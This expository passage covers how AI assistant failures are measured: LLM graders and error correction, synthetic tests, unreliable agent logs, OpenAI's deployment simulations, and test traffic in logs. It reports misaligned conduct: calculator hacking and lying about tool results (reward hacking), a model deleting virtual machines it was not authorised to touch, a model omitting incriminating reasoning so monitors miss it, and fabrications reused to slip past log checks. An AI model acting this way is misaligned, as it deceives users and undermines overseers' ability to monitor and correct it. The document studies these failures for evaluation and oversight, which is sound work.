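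Reading many more records by hand is expensive, so companies use language models as graders. Suppose the shop's grader flags 95% of failures (its *sensitivity*) and passes 99% of good outputs (its *specificity*). Even with rates this high, the share of its flags that are correct (its *precision*) depends heavily on how often the assistant fails. The table shows the grader's expected results on 80,000 requests at three failure rates.

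| True failure rate | Failures | Failures flagged | Good outputs flagged | Share of requests flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 2,400 | 2,280 | 776 | 3.82% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 76 | 799 | 1.094% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 7.6 | 800 | 1.009% | 0.9% |

When 0.1% of outputs are failures, about eleven of every twelve outputs the grader flags are actually good. The grader flags 95% of failures and only 1% of good outputs, but there are 999 good outputs for every failure. Counting flags would therefore give a failure rate of 1.094%, about eleven times the true rate.

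A formula from epidemiology, the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, corrects for this. The share of requests that the grader flags consists of the failures it catches and the good outputs it wrongly flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for language-model graders, gives:

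failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures from the table's middle row, this is (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00094 / 0.94, or 0.1%, which is correct.

The correction is this accurate only if the shop knows the grader's error rates exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them from records that people have labelled. If the shop uses a specificity of 99% but the true value is 98.9%, the grader flags 1.194% of requests and the formula returns 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the true value is 99.1%, the formula returns a negative number. To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 good outputs, nearly half the month's requests.

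*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. Its grader correctly marked 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs as dissimilar, a specificity of 96.8%. The correction works only when the grader flags at least 3.2% of pairs as similar, and below that the study sets the estimate to zero. Setting it to zero is reasonable for a common event but useless for one that occurs once in a thousand cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number.

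When failures are rare, the shop can have people check all 875 flags, which would confirm the 76 real failures and remove the false flags. It would still have to estimate how many failures the grader missed. If people also read 1,000 random requests that the grader had cleared and found no failures, the other cleared requests could still contain more than 200. The shop would know of 76 failures and could rule out a total much above 300.

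No formula helps when the grader never raises a flag. In one batch of 100 conversations from the coffee-ordering agent, the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate. (The agent was in service, but a program had generated the customers' side of these conversations. They were therefore test traffic, and deliberately difficult.)

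The language model behind the check had often flagged the problem. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, which a log audit could have used as starting points. Of these notes, 114 described a fault in the cart or in the confirmation of an order. The rubric had only three categories, so the model filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check didn't use these grades. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the rubric and the way the check was set up more than the model's ability to detect faults.

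### The case for synthetic records

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, has encountered the problem of false flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's graders, which check for problems such as unsafe advice, excessive praise and truncated answers. Over six months, the graders produced 2.5 million verdicts and flagged 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined every flag and failed to corroborate 94% of them.

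This doesn't prove that 94% of the flags were wrong, since the second model could also have missed failures. The 140,000 also isn't a count of failures in real use, because the system grades generated test cases as well as samples of production traffic. But an incident with one grader shows how large the errors could be. After a vendor upgraded the underlying model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day, and the team found that only the measurement had changed. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the grader's error rates stay constant, so it would have given a badly wrong answer that day.

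MagicSchool responded by choosing a model for each grader separately, rewriting rubrics to reserve a failing grade for clear and serious problems, and running many of the graders up to five times on the same output. A flag now goes to the main review queue only if every run gives the output a failing grade. If errors were independent across runs, a grader with 95% sensitivity would catch a given failure in all five runs only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), but it would almost never flag a good output all five times. Repeated runs of one model with one rubric tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice the rule misses fewer failures and removes fewer false flags than this calculation suggests.

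To measure the improvement, the team used 2,482 synthetic cases built around unusual situations. Before the changes, 21 graders raised 4,002 flags on these cases, of which 24 were correct. Afterwards they raised 88, of which 43 were correct. Precision rose from 0.6% to 49%, and the graders also found more real failures. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison: the team used partly automatic rules to judge the earlier flags but judged all the later ones by hand, and it tuned the graders on the same 2,482 cases. Precision may also differ in production. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer failures, which lowers precision, but also fewer good outputs that look like failures, which raises it.

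MagicSchool built its test sets from synthetic cases because the failures it most wants to catch are too rare in production to measure directly. This rarity is the best argument against relying on logs. If a chatbot mishandles a student's crisis once in 100,000 messages, a random sample of 10,000 messages has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. Even a sample with one would provide almost no evidence of whether the grader can catch the next. MagicSchool instead wrote or generated 570 severe failures, from 12 to 79 for each grader, and people confirmed every one. The recalibrated graders caught them all. The tests required no student conversations.

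The argument is convincing for testing whether a grader catches a known, severe failure, although 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 73.5%. But synthetic failures don't show how often the product fails, and they include only failures that someone could describe in advance. Rohlfs and colleagues concede that their synthetic cases may underrepresent contested or culturally specific failures that production traffic would reveal. They also built five broad graders to catch new types of failure that the specific graders didn't cover. Even after recalibration, these flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of the benchmark cases, far too many for the review queue. The team now prefers to choose the most important instructions and build a specific grader for each, so a novel failure may get past all of them.

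### Known patterns and new ones

In Wu's June study, a person reading the assistant's output discovered most of the silent failures. In the October follow-up, Wu tried to automate part of that reading with an *observer*, which checks the assistant's daily output for cases where the assistant turned an internal error into a plausible story, like the invented crisis at Hugging Face.

The observer works in two stages. First, five fixed rules check for signs that Wu had seen in earlier incidents, such as an error code in a news digest or strong claims from a weak source. If a rule matches, a language model then examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word. The program discards any quotation that it can't find in the text. Wu added this requirement after an early version read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete document, which ended in the middle of a word, and reported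 that the document was truncated.

Wu tested the rules on 14 texts. They caught all six examples of known patterns and raised no false alarms on four good texts. They missed all four new patterns, including an invented announcement that a conference had accepted a paper. The six successes are expected, because Wu had derived the rules from those incidents. They do show that the observer can catch a repeat of a known pattern, especially since it missed each case when the relevant rule was switched off.

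The language model in the second stage might have recognised some of the new patterns, but this test didn't include it. In daily operation it would not have received them either, because it normally runs only after a rule has found something. This avoids charges on days when the rules find nothing, but it also means the observer misses any failure that triggers no rule.

A larger limit is that the observer reads only the assistant's output. Wu reviewed 24 past incidents and judged that any such program would miss 16 of them because they left no faulty text. One example is a backup that never ran. The observer could fully detect three of the other incidents and partly detect five. A log audit that reads only conversations has the same limit, however good its reviewers are. Finding the missing backup requires comparing the record with a list of what should have happened.

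Wu then let the observer's verdicts affect the assistant's quality scores and alerts, but the observer produced none in 12 days of live operation. Before looking at these data, Wu had committed to reporting such a result as an absence of evidence, so the study reports the observer's live precision as undefined. Either the assistant had no such failures in those 12 days or the observer couldn't detect them. A later event favours the second explanation for at least some failures. On August 18, after the 12 days had ended, Wu read a nightly summary and noticed that the assistant had invented a category of source reliability and had rated a social media post higher than it deserved. The observer had no rule for either fault, so Wu added one the same day.

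### Missing and false records

All the methods so far assume that the log is accurate. In most agent systems, the log comes only from the *harness*, the software that calls the model, runs its tools and records the results. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

The study also found a gap in practice. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but its record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. SWE-agent rejected replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the saved records lacked the rejected calls. Because each record looked complete, an auditor counting the model's invalid tool calls would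 have unknowingly counted too few. Only 33 of the 365 unaltered records in the study would have misled a reader, and SWE-agent had written nearly all of these.

Careful reading often misses such faults. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one item in each copy. Of three models, the one best at telling altered records from untouched ones noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the untouched records. Panels of three people noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. The same three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, so a reader can diagnose a problem well from a record without being able to tell whether the record is true. The researchers had revised the alterations until a strong model could no longer pick them out. Accidental faults may be easier to spot, although the gaps in SWE-agent's records were not.

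A *hash chain*, a series of codes that reveals any later change to a log, doesn't detect entries that were false when they were written. The researchers added one to a harness, then made the harness omit a reply or invent a sentence as it wrote the log. The hash chain verified all 28 false records because nobody had changed them afterwards.

A second record, made outside the harness, did work. A separate program stored everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process the agent started, and every file it changed. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 untouched records. Dai and colleagues had fixed the comparison rules before these runs began. They tested only coding tasks of up to seven minutes. A model that knew the rules also got 35 fabrications past the comparison by reusing genuine sentences, until the researchers tightened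 it.

The shop already has something similar for the most important part of its log, because its bank or payment company keeps its own record of every refund. Comparing the two records would reveal a refund that the assistant made but the log omits, or one that the log lists but no customer received.

False records also arise by accident and can persist for months. For about five months, two jobs in the personal assistant sent notes to its knowledge base in a format the receiving program couldn't read. The program discarded the text, saved a meaningless fragment, printed "recorded" and reported success. Wu found 327 of these notes, and only because a count that should have been positive was zero. When one of two message channels failed for eight hours, every job recorded its delivery as failed, although the other channel had delivered everything. An auditor who relied on these records would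 have counted some failures as successes and some successes as failures. One program meant to verify a log reported that all was well even when someone had deleted the whole log. The observer's score history was also unreliable for a while, because the observer's tests had written invented failures into it.

### Customers who leave without complaining

Even a complete and accurate log ends when the customer stops writing, and users rarely say that they are unhappy. In 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant, *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found only 65 clicks on the dislike button and 199 complaints, but 10,337 cases in which users repeated a question and 4,773 in which they rephrased one. Repetition can lead an auditor to failures that nobody reported, but it isn't proof of failure. A customer may repeat a refund request because her connection dropped, or because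 she didn't like a correct answer.

Users who do complain often leave soon afterwards. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant replied poorly to the complaint. The log can't show whether those users gave up, called the company or solved the problem themselves. Other users never notice the error. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chatbots so little useful feedback, said they passed on answers with little checking when they were short of time or the stakes were low. If a user copies a wrong answer and never comes back to it, the log looks the same as it would if the answer had been right.

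Model graders can't yet make up for the missing complaints. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on equal numbers of replies that users had liked and replies they had disliked. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate, but it recognised only 61.5% of the disliked replies and wrongly rejected 10.9% of the liked ones. If a grader with these error rates were run on the refund assistant's log, about 15% of its flags would be correct, and it would miss more than 900 of the 2,400 monthly failures. Refund errors may be easier to recognise than the long-winded or insensitive replies that make up much of Hong and colleagues' collection.

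### Privacy limits on reading logs

Reviewers may not be allowed to read the records they need. Privacy controls slowed Anthropic's engineers when they tried to reproduce the faults of August 2025. Companies can reduce this conflict between privacy and auditing by analysing conversations without showing them to people. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how Anthropic's system Clio does this. A language model extracts the main points of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar conversations, filters the groups and summarises them, and another model checks the summaries for private information.

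Such a system could show the shop that many customers were asking about refunds for voucher orders, which would justify a closer look. It couldn't confirm that one customer received 50 dollars instead of 60, because it removes the details a reviewer would need. The privacy protection is also imperfect, and *CLIOPATRA* mainly examines how an attacker might extract private information from the summaries.

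Another approach is to ask users for permission. The conversations in *UXBench* came from users who had joined a voluntary programme that allowed research on their logs. The researchers removed identifying details and discarded conversations with sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content. These precautions are sensible, but they change which users and conversations are studied. People who volunteer may use an assistant differently from those who don't, and failures in the discarded conversations may be among the most serious. If the refund shop audited only customers who had agreed to it, a random sample would give the failure rate for those customers but could not show whether the assistant fails more often for everyone else.

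## How well tests and replayed logs predict failures in service

A log audit finds failures only after customers have encountered them. Suppose the online shop wants to know how often a new language model would fail in its refund assistant before replacing the old one. Its test suite has too few voucher orders for a reliable estimate, and its log contains only the old model's answers. But the shop could have the new model answer customers' requests from the log, then grade the answers before any customer sees them. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation* and has begun to use it in its safety reviews before releasing a model.

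### From old conversations to a forecast

The version that Williams and colleagues tested has these steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the old model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each of these openings, in an environment as close as possible to the live service.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of failure, and add any to the list of known kinds.
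4. Freeze a grader for each kind, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results.
5. Use the share of replies that each grader flags as the forecast for that kind of failure.
6. If the model goes into service, run the same graders on its real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Randomly sampled openings have roughly the same mix of requests as real use, so they will include voucher orders even if nobody at the shop has recognised these as a separate kind of request.

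The simulation stops after one reply, so it leaves out how customers respond to the new model. If the new assistant asks a confusing question, the simulation won't contain the customer's muddled answer or the wrong refund that follows. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

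The study, which OpenAI announced in June 2026, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine involved misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded the replies, using a separate prompt for each kind of failure.

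The sample left out business customers, API traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also left out OpenAI's employees, which probably removed much of the company's own testing. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of how people use OpenAI's models.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They finished the revised forecasts after the release, but couldn't have fitted them to the results.

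Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a method OpenAI already used for release decisions, which checks whether a new model fails on more or fewer of the real prompts that made earlier models fail. The comparison covered only disallowed content because the older method didn't cover misalignment. In 13 cases, the real failure rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the older method did so in 7 (54%). With misalignment included, the simulation was right about 84% of the large changes.

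Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the method couldn't predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7, a much smaller gap. The simulation also had no advantage when rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5. It was right in 8 of these 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, so both did about as well as chance. Mistakes about small changes matter less, but developers can't know before release which changes will be small.

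The forecasts of actual rates were equally uneven. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of failure | Real rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
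| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they became more common.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the three models. For a failure with a real rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The correlation between the forecasts and the real rates is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this accuracy is possible without simulation, because failures that are common with one model tend to be common with the next. For GPT-5.4, using the previous model's published rates as the forecast also gives a median error of about a factor of 1.5. The correlation with the real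 rates is about 0.87 for this method and 0.88 for the simulation.

### The failed test against "nothing changes"

Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers had committed to testing whether the simulation was more accurate than assuming that nothing changes. It wasn't. They scored each forecast with a penalty that is lowest when the forecast equals the real rate:

penalty = −[k × log p + (1 − k) × log(1 − p)]

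Here *p* is the forecast and *k* is the real rate. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The researchers then calculated how often chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the simulation. If neither method is better, each of the 20 differences in penalty was equally likely to favour either method. They therefore reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination, more than a million in all, and 66% of the combinations gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation (a p-value of 0.66).

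The simulation may still be useful, because twenty kinds of failure are few for such a test and the penalty gives most weight to the common ones. Excluding fabricated facts would have made the simulation's average better than the old rates' average. But its success in predicting lies about tools helped its average almost as much as fabricated facts hurt it, so it would be wrong to discard only the bad result.

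Williams and colleagues corrected two errors in the test after seeing the outcomes. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates seem less predictive than they were. Another error had weakened the estimates from difficult prompts. The corrections raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66 against the old rates and from 0.006 to 0.047 against the difficult prompts. Because the researchers already knew the outcomes when they made the corrections, they don't treat 0.047 as confirmation. Both corrections worked against their own method, which is some reason to trust the report.

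The simulation did best where failure rates changed substantially. Its forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than GPT-5.2's rate was for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Before release, however, a developer can see only the predicted changes. The simulation predicted that six rates would at least roughly double or halve. Four of them moved in the predicted direction and two in the opposite direction. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate before release, but weak evidence that a problem has gone away.

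### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

One of the two wrong predictions concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. For example, if a user asks for 18% of a bill, the model might type the calculation into the browser and present the result as research. The arithmetic may be correct, but the user is misled about where the answer came from. OpenAI classifies this as *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in training in a way the developers didn't intend.

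Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's release and concluded that their automated audit would have discovered the behaviour in advance. This is encouraging, because the old model's conversations didn't have to contain the failure for the new model to produce it. But it is a single success in hindsight, with a failure that was unusually common in GPT-5.1. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment, and the researchers conclude that none occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes that the audit notices every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one success is little support for that.

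Calculator hacking also produced the largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Someone using the forecast to decide whether to release the model would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. In this experiment the model and the mix of requests are both right, so any difference from the real rate must come from the simulated environment, apart from chance. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment is the same for both, so a difference here comes from the change in what users asked. The total error is the product of the two:

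forecast / real rate = (rate on old openings / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / real rate)

The two errors can partly cancel. If the old openings make a failure look 1.5 times as common as it is and the environment makes it look half as common, the forecast will be 75% of the real rate.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. A shop could make the same mistake by simulating its assistant with a slightly different system prompt or an older version of the order tool.

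Developers can check for this before release by replaying the old model's traffic through the old model and comparing the simulated rate with the real one. They can also compare the new model's simulation with the old model's. Simulations gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both far below the real rates of 56.0 and 63.4. A developer who compared the GPT-5.4 simulation with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected harassment to fall by about a third. Comparing the two simulations would have led them to expect almost no change, which is much closer to what happened.

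OpenAI took this approach for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. In the model's *system card*, the safety report published with a new model, OpenAI predicts about 30% fewer false claims of completed work than with GPT-5.5. The simulation also produced no calculator hacking. The earlier simulation badly underestimated that failure, so its absence is reassuring only if the environment now reproduces the browser tool properly. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5, the median error was still 1.5.

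The mix of requests can also change while a model is in service. For the typical kind of failure in the study, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but it still suggests that developers should sample their most recent traffic. Even recent traffic can differ from the traffic that follows. For example, the refund shop's requests from November would be a poor guide to January, when people return Christmas presents.

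### Simulating the tools

Replaying requests is harder when the model can take actions. If the shop's new model answered last month's requests using the live refund tool, it would refund thousands of customers a second time. If the tool did nothing, the model might detect that, or get stuck at a step that works in service. OpenAI addresses this by having another language model make up the tools' results.

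Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. The simulator could consult the original record, so that a repeated tool call got the same result as before. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the same opening with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give about the same result as the second figure.

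This is good evidence that the simulated results look plausible to GPT-5.4, but plausible results can still be wrong. Suppose the real refund tool times out once in 500 calls, and the new assistant responds by paying twice. A simulator that always returns "refund completed" would hide every double payment, and it would be hard to recognise as fake in any single conversation. With access to the original record, the simulator can reproduce such errors. The record helps less when the new model takes a different route from the old one, which is when developers most need to know what will happen.

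Comparing failure rates is a more direct check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4, the misalignment rates were close to those in the real sessions, although OpenAI says they were only "just about" within the error bars. OpenAI used the later GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge of its own simulations, and it picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time, which is still close to guessing but not as close as 49.5%.

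The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size in its employees' real use, although such actions remained rare. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. The prediction was easier than a forecast from old traffic alone, because some of the openings used in the simulation came from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

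### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers, who normally can't replay a company's private conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their chats. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

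*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used conversations that were two to three years old. About two thirds of them had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. GPT-5.1 still committed calculator hacking on these conversations at a rate similar to its rate in service. An outside group without access to OpenAI's logs could therefore have found this failure, provided it knew how to recognise it.

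Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for failures connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such kinds of failure as for the rest. But they also report an average error of only 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include those six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. The difference in accuracy is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

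Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. In Williams and colleagues' tests, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For concealed uncertainty, Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

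Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults that ordinary chats also reveal, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about refusals. The agreement therefore may not mean that ordinary chats can identify which models are dangerous in extreme situations. They concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

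### The same graders before and after release

OpenAI ran these studies on its own models, mostly with data that nobody else can examine. Preregistration and the published corrections reduce the risk that it presented only favourable results, but they don't correct grading errors. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates, so if a grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while both differ from the true failure rate.

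Suppose the shop's grader catches 95% of failures and passes 99% of good outputs. The old assistant fails on 0.1% of requests and the new one on 0.05%. The grader will flag 1.094% of the old assistant's answers and 1.047% of the new one's. A good simulation and the live log would both give 1.047% for the new assistant, about 21 times its true failure rate. The shop would conclude that almost nothing had changed, although failures had fallen by half. False flags can therefore make a prediction of no change look more accurate than it is.

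OpenAI's graders must very rarely flag good replies by mistake, because the failure rates in the study are so low. For extremism, the real rate with GPT-5.4 was 4.6 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000 would have produced about 10 false flags per 100,000, and even two would be a large share of 4.6. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but that the graders may be imperfect. OpenAI says the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision. Fabricated facts had the most influence on the result of the test against the old rates, so better grading might have changed that result in either direction.

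Graders that read a model's reasoning can also miss failures when the model leaves incriminating information out of that reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Other tests in the system card suggest that Astra does respect restrictions better, but some of the drop in flags could come from failures that the grader can no longer recognise. Measuring the rate again after release wouldn't reveal this, because the grader would miss the same failures in real traffic.

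As in a log audit, people have to check the graders by hand. They also have to compare the forecasts with outcomes repeatedly, which is difficult while the method keeps changing. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's traffic before releasing GPT-5.5, and warned that changes in the traffic and in its own processing made the estimates imperfect. By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. Running the old version alongside the new one for a while would solve this, but would take more computing.

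Similar forecasts from other developers, with their own models and graders, would be even more convincing. In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent read production logs at Netflix and rewrite the descriptions of tools on three servers. On tasks the coding agent hadn't seen, other agents then succeeded more often with one server's tools, and had fewer tool errors and lower costs with the other two. These results support using logs to repair a system, but the study didn't test whether replayed logs predict failure rates.

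Ravichandran and colleagues ran each of their benchmark tasks 30 times because an agent can handle the same task differently each time. This variation largely averages out in a forecast based on hundreds of thousands of openings.

### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, but a service with 100 million conversations a month would have about ten such failures in that time. Ten wrongly formatted dates a month don't matter, but ten responses giving detailed help with an attack may be far too many.

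Targeted tests can find such failures with much less effort because they create the rare situation directly. Suppose one refund request in a million contains a trick meant to make the assistant refund every order on an account, and the trick works 10% of the time. The failure occurs once in ten million requests. If the shop's testers write 100 requests with the trick, they can expect about ten failures. They will learn that the assistant is vulnerable, but not how often customers try the trick.

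Multiplying the two figures gives the overall rate, as with voucher orders, but only while the share of such requests stays the same. A swindler who finds that the trick works may send it thousands of times and tell others. Last month's log would then be almost useless as a forecast, but the 10% from the targeted test would still be correct. This is the strongest reason to test for deliberate abuse separately, no matter how many conversations a company can replay.

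Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could estimate rarer failures by oversampling risky openings and then weighting the results to correct for it. Such estimates can be unstable when one failure has a large weight, and the method still needs openings that can lead to the failure. If the shop's new assistant can also change delivery addresses, the old log will contain few requests that test this, because customers had no reason to ask. The shop will have to write those cases itself before it deploys the assistant.

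## How test traffic enters field logs and distorts them

Log audits and deployment simulations both start with a sample of customers' requests. So far, the refund shop has sampled only the 80,000 real requests in its monthly log and left out the 20,000 checks. If the shop can't tell the two apart, its sample will include checks, and its figures will describe a mixture of customers' requests and checks.

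### Routes into the log

These are the common routes, with the traces each would typically leave in the refund assistant's log if the shop stores the content of requests:

| Source of the requests | What the log contains |
| --- | --- |
| Developers trying a feature | A few requests in working hours, reworded and repeated within minutes, mostly about whatever is new |
| Regression tests on the live service | The same messages in the same order after every release |
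| Uptime probes, which check that the service responds | One short request at a fixed interval, day and night, nearly always successful |
| Load tests, which check how much traffic it can handle | Thousands of near-identical requests within minutes, with slow replies and time-outs |
| Security scans | Malformed or hostile messages, many of which end in a refusal or an error |
| Benchmark runs through a public interface | Hundreds of self-contained questions, often nothing to do with refunds, with no follow-up |
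| Demonstration accounts | A few invented customers with tidy order histories, whose claims always succeed |
| Customers trying the system out | Riddles, trick questions and odd requests from ordinary accounts |

A small program can produce a lot of this traffic. An uptime probe that sends one request every five minutes makes 8,640 requests in a 30-day month, which would be more than 40% of the shop's 20,000 checks.

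Software that counts requests usually includes every valid one, regardless of why it was sent. Coveo, which provides search services for other companies' websites, counts every query that has valid credentials and returns no error. Coveo's *About bot traffic* lists site monitoring as a legitimate reason for automated requests. Coveo later filters some automated traffic out of its analytics, but those queries still count towards the client's usage. A client can therefore see two different totals for the same month. Neither is a reliable count of real use, because the filters miss some bots.

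Benchmark runs are hard to recognise when outsiders can use a service for any purpose. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses 14.44 million requests that outside AI agents sent over six months to DeepResearch-Gym, a search service designed to make research experiments reproducible. Researchers may well use such a service to compare agents on fixed sets of questions. If many of the requests came from such tests, the log, which the study presents as a view of agents "operating in the wild", partly reflects what benchmark designers ask rather than what people want agents to find out.

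Tests can also end up in the logs of organisations that never agreed to them. In 2026, some AI laboratories' tests reached the live systems of outside organisations, where they appeared as real events.

### Customers who try the system out

If a customer asks the refund assistant a riddle to see how clever it is, the riddle is test traffic because her purpose is to check the system. If she asks the same riddle for entertainment, it is real use. One conversation can contain both, for example if she tests the assistant with a riddle and then asks for the $60 she is owed. No classifier that reads only the log can determine why she asked the riddle.

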